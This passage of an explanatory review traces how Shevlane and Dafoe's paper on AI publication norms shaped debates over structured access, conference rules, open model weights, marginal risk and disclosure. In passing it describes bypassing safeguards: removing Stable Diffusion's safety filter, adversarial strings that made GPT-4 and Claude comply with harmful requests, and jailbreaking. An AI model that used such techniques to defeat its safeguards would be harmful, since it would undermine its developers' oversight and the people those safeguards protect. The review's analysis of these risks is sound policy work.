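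This is good evidence that disclosure can help even when no patch exists. But it worked because the organizations that held the data could stop publishing it, and ordinary people cannot simply stop using the telephone. The warning also came too late for people whose records were already public.

Hall and colleagues are mostly concerned with letting outsiders examine AI systems for faults, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe ask about research that helps people use AI against others. Hall and colleagues see only limited parallels between that kind of misuse and security. They point to encrypted messaging, which criminals use but which also protects dissidents and journalists, and say the right choice depends on the context. They also mention a suggestion that biosecurity, where weaknesses are similarly hard to fix, may be a better comparison for AI.

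Lent and colleagues apply the norms of computer security more directly. They audited 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks and defenses involving language models and faulted the 36% that came without usable open code. They argue that attackers will always find time to rebuild a published attack, while busy defenders need the code. But releasing code also helps attackers who lack the skill to rebuild an attack, so it could favor either side. The audit did not measure how many such attackers there are or how many defenders need the code.

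None of the 80 papers reported warning a model's maker before publication. Lent and colleagues recommend giving such a warning 60 to 90 days ahead where possible, and cite a case in which one worked. Carlini and colleagues reported a weakness to OpenAI and published their 2024 paper only after the company had acted to reduce the risk. Coordinated disclosure suits a case like this, where one company controls the vulnerable system.

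Hall and colleagues, Lent and colleagues, and Heldt and colleagues present evidence relevant to Shevlane and Dafoe's argument, but they do not cite it or respond to it directly.

Even when the weakness is in an AI product, its maker may be unable to fix it. Lent and colleagues acknowledge that developers often cannot fix a flaw in a model by changing a few lines of code, and that retraining may be too expensive. Company policies reflect this difficulty. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 companies selling AI products had no public channel for reporting flaws, and that only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies.

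The companies that did mention such problems were most willing to accept reports of familiar security failures, such as one customer gaining access to another's data. They were much less willing to accept reports of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to bypass its safety restrictions. Only 3 of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaking treated it as eligible. Google explained in its policy that it may not be feasible to prevent jailbreaking completely, and OpenAI excluded some issues because they "cannot be fixed directly".

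A company with an exclusion of this kind may still address the problem. Piao and colleagues note that Google has a separate program for reports of abuse and Anthropic actively seeks reports about the safety of its models. These companies can at least change the services they run, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

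## How has the paper influenced the release of AI research, and who disputes it?

Shevlane and Dafoe's paper has influenced later arguments about releasing AI models, as citations and Shevlane's own work show. Its influence on the practices of laboratories and conferences is much harder to establish. Some of these practices resemble its advice but could have come from elsewhere.

### From publication to structured access

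For his dissertation, Shevlane conducted 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. He studied three attempts to change how researchers share their work: OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, its online service for access to GPT-3, and new ethics rules at AI conferences. The dissertation helps explain why restraint was hard to organize, but it does not test the 2020 paper's claim about attackers and defenders, because Shevlane did not try to establish how large the risks were.

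In AI, the conference paper is the main system governing who may see, use and pass on knowledge. Reviewers judge papers on scientific merit, authors normally post their code and models with them, and employers look at publications when they hire and promote. Once a paper is out, its authors can demand credit for their ideas but cannot control how others use them. Powerful models therefore spread as by-products of ordinary science, with what Shevlane calls a kind of "diplomatic immunity". He found a few minor successes in changing this, but progress was slow, and researchers and the field's institutions resisted it.

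Shevlane and Dafoe's rule of deciding as if for the whole field is harder to follow in practice because a researcher who holds back work may give up credit and career prospects.

The 2020 paper compared different things a researcher could publish, such as an idea, the code or the weights. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that this choice was too narrow, because a trained model is a tool as well as information. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let people use it by sending inputs and receiving outputs, without giving them what they would need to copy or alter it.

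Structured access requires controls on who may use the model and for what, as well as controls that stop users from escaping those limits by modifying the model or building their own version. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane gives the example of OpenAI's rules for GPT-3, which prohibited uses such as targeted political advertising. OpenAI could watch for violations and cut off the people responsible.

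Withholding part of a release rarely prevents misuse while preserving good uses, because the same information usually serves both. Shevlane describes DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often gave offensive replies. Its developers published the model but left out the final code needed to produce text. People who found a substitute online could use the full chatbot, and others couldn't use it at all. Developers also can't recall a published file if harm appears later, though they can restrict or withdraw a service.

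Structured access gives developers an option between publishing a model and withholding it. It protects people much less once somebody else publishes a comparable model or steals the weights.

OpenAI was already offering GPT-3 this way, for commercial as well as safety reasons, when Shevlane named the practice and set out a rationale for it. He used GPT-3 as an early example.

### Conference rules and the Partnership on AI

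In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to include a statement of their work's "broader impact". Authors interpreted this differently, with some describing only benefits, others only risks, and others including matters such as research ethics. For 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asked more explicitly about negative effects on society. Shevlane and Dafoe's paper was published the same year as the original requirement, but the timing is no evidence that one led to the other.

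A broader set of proposals appeared in Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and other groups. It makes six recommendations, two for each of three audiences:

- Individual researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used. They should also make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
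- Research leaders should review consequences early in a project and commend people who identify possible harms.
- Conferences and journals should assess how seriously authors engage with consequences. A separate panel should decide whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands.

The separate panel matters because authors might hide risks if admitting them could get a paper rejected.

The white paper does not cite Shevlane and Dafoe's paper. Shevlane gave feedback on it, and it cites a 2021 article on impact statements that Dafoe co-wrote. Both men were part of the same discussion, but this does not show that their framework shaped the recommendations.

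Some of Partnership on AI's reasoning resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's. It wants authors to report computing power partly because this indicates how easily malicious groups could train a similar model, which bears on counterfactual possession. But it also advises authors to concentrate on the capability their paper adds and to cite earlier work for the general risks, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept that adding little to the literature justifies publishing. The two positions are compatible because Partnership on AI advises authors only on what to discuss and leaves the decision about publication to the panel. Three years later, the same difference became central to the dispute over open model weights.

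### The case against some open models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the most explicit use of the framework in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They listed the framework's factors and applied them to foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. They accepted that openness had done more good than harm for most software and AI, but argued that some highly capable models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

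Much of Seger and colleagues' case concerns people who could never have built a model like Llama 2 themselves. They estimated that training its largest version, whose weights Meta published in 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Running it on a 750-word prompt cost at most 6 cents.

Anyone with the weights can also remove a developer's safeguards. Deleting one line of code disabled the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and further training can restore abilities that a developer has removed. Publishing one model can also weaken the safeguards on others. Researchers used the weights of open models to construct strings of characters that also made closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude, comply with harmful requests.

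Seger and colleagues, though, reported a stronger claim than the earlier paper made. They wrote that Shevlane and Dafoe had tentatively concluded that publication will tilt the balance toward attackers "as AI models grow in capability and complexity". Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion only compared AI research with computer security. They expected more powerful AI to create new opportunities for misuse, but did not argue that the balance would keep moving toward attackers.

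Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly concerned with AI that exploits human habits. Seger and colleagues added that developers struggle to fix faults in the models themselves, such as bias learned from training data. Even when a fix exists, users may refuse it because a safety update often removes something the model could do before. These are good reasons for caution about releasing model weights, but Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paper provides little evidence for them.

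Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative and said the balance would vary with the model and its use. They were more confident that open release favors attackers more in AI than in software, which is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's original comparison.

### How much risk does an open model add?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues criticized studies that described a danger without showing how much of it came from open models. They did not try to refute Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paper, which they cited for the point that the balance between attackers and defenders can be unstable.

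They called this added danger marginal risk. It is the risk from intentional misuse that open models create beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
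4. Present evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that only one, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, covered every step of their risk assessment framework. The six incomplete studies included Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 discussion of voice-cloning fraud and Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They objected that Seger and colleagues identified no particular attackers, did not say how common malware attacks already were, and did not compare open models with web searches or with closed models whose safeguards users had bypassed. Kapoor and colleagues added that such gaps did not prove a study wrong, only that it had not by itself demonstrated an increase in risk.

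This criticism is fair, though Seger and colleagues were mainly arguing about models that did not yet exist, so no record of past incidents could have settled their argument. They could still have said which attackers they had in mind.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Altered sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
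| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to governments | People targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers had long used automated tools | People already used Photoshop and simpler AI; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defenses | Layers of protection, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same search tools | Platforms could remove images, but the software had spread widely |
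| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Many real cases; people could adapt open models to depict a particular person |
| Ease of defense | Defenders could use AI too, and had better access to their own systems | Models could run on a phone, so containing them was infeasible; acting against distribution was more practical |
| Main assumptions | Defenders would keep better tools, and the balance would not change dramatically | Misuse of models already released would continue |

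They judged the marginal risk low in the software case and considerable for sexual images. This contrast fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument well. Defenders can find and repair the same software flaws that attackers find, but sexual images involve no flaw to patch, and the people they depict can do little to protect themselves in advance.

### Which baseline is right?

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Shevlane and Dafoe about what a release should be compared with. Kapoor and colleagues usually compare it with what is already available, so under their approach a model that repeats what people can read on Wikipedia adds little risk. Shevlane and Dafoe's field-wide rule leaves both the existing literature and whatever others will soon publish out of the comparison.

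Nobody can withdraw weights once people have downloaded them, so withholding another model of the same quality may stop very few attackers while denying everyone else its benefits. The marginal approach correctly accounts for this. It also prevents critics from blaming a new model for harm that was happening anyway.

Small increases in the risk of misuse accumulate across releases. Suppose each of ten successive releases increases the number of people able to carry out some attack by 5%. Together they raise the number by 63%, even though no single release looks important. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a careless early release makes later ones look safer. Once the weights of Stable Diffusion were public in 2022, the developer of a similar image generator could truthfully say that its own release added little.

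The field-wide rule avoids that mistake, but it goes too far in setting aside the existing literature, which a field cannot unpublish. It would make more sense to start from what is already public and treat anything still unreleased as a decision for the whole field. Kapoor and colleagues' framework permits this because it allows comparison with hypothetical alternatives as well as with the present. They also acknowledge that identifying a need for developers to coordinate does not make them do it.

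### Which judgments have events overtaken?

The judgment about software flaws has held up worst. Kapoor and colleagues illustrated what models could do in 2024 by showing ChatGPT and Llama 2 each spotting a known flaw in a short piece of code. In Heldt and colleagues' 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 exploited nearly all of the public flaws. It is no longer safe to assume that better models will leave the balance between attackers and defenders much the same.

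But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so that result does not measure what open weights add. The finding of low marginal risk is out of date, though no one can tell how much the risk has changed without repeating the analysis on current open models.

Kapoor and colleagues also cited two studies from early 2024, which found that language models did not give significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. Those studies tested much weaker models than those available in 2026, so they are poor evidence about current risks. The judgment about sexual images has held up better. Its main premise was that people would keep using models they had already downloaded, which later safeguards cannot prevent.

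### Giving defenders better access

Many release decisions now concern who should get a model first. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed "differential access" to models with strong cyber abilities. Developers would arrange access so that defenders gained an advantage over attackers, using one of three approaches:

- **Promote access** to lower-risk abilities, for example by publishing weights or helping defenders adopt the tools.
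- **Manage access** to riskier abilities by checking who users are and controlling what each of them can do.
- **Deny by default** access to the most dangerous abilities, and admit only a few carefully vetted defenders.

The choice also depends on how securely a defender can use the model and how many other people rely on that defender. In one of the institute's example schemes, a small trusted group uses the model to find flaws in software and get better at detecting attacks. Anthropic's 2026 flaw-finding project with about 50 partners resembles this. In another scheme, the model's owner keeps tight control of it and uses it to test other organizations' defenses.

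Kapoor and colleagues noticed that a developer running an online service may be unable to tell an attacker from a defender by the request alone, since searching code for flaws is not necessarily misuse. Vetting users helps because the developer then knows who sent the request.

Small organizations may gain little directly. In the institute's example of managed access to a high-risk system, small businesses and the general public are excluded and have to rely on their software suppliers and security contractors, which is why *Asymmetry by Design* suggests giving priority to defenders whose work protects others. It also warns that if developers deny these tools to all defenders, attackers may still steal them or get similar ones from open models just behind the leading ones.

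Differential access is similar to Shevlane and Dafoe's suggestion that researchers favor defenders in what they release, though it goes much further. The similarity is not proof that the idea came from their paper.

The security case for open weights is strongest when comparable weights are already public. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests promoting access then, because restricting one more model does little to stop attackers and may deprive defenders. Like other arguments from marginal risk, this one depends on someone else having already released comparable weights.

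Other arguments for open weights are unrelated to misuse. Kapoor and colleagues note that a hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to the developer, and that researchers can repeat an experiment on an open model even after the developer retires it. Open weights also prevent a few companies from deciding alone how models may behave.

Shevlane partly answers these points by suggesting that developers could let scientists run detailed analyses remotely and let a neutral body decide which uses to permit. But remote access does not help a hospital that must keep its data on its own machines.

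### Disclosure in safety research

Safety researchers face the same problem, because an account of how a model's safeguards fail can help people defeat them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) sets out a code of conduct for such research, with four levels of disclosure. The code makes openness the default but allows documented exceptions for dangerous information. Under the code, a team that withholds material must list what it is withholding, explain why, describe its precautions, say how others can get access, and state a condition for reconsidering the decision.

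That last requirement would have been useful to OpenAI during the staged release of GPT-2.

The code is still a proposal. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act acceptably by human standards, and found that only one met a basic test of transparency. None cited an independent check of its central claim. In a separate trial on eight papers, agreement between scorers reached 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This suggests reviewers could apply the code fairly consistently, but not that it would reduce misuse. Navaie also expects the first teams that adopt the code to be at a disadvantage, and therefore thinks institutions have to coordinate its adoption.
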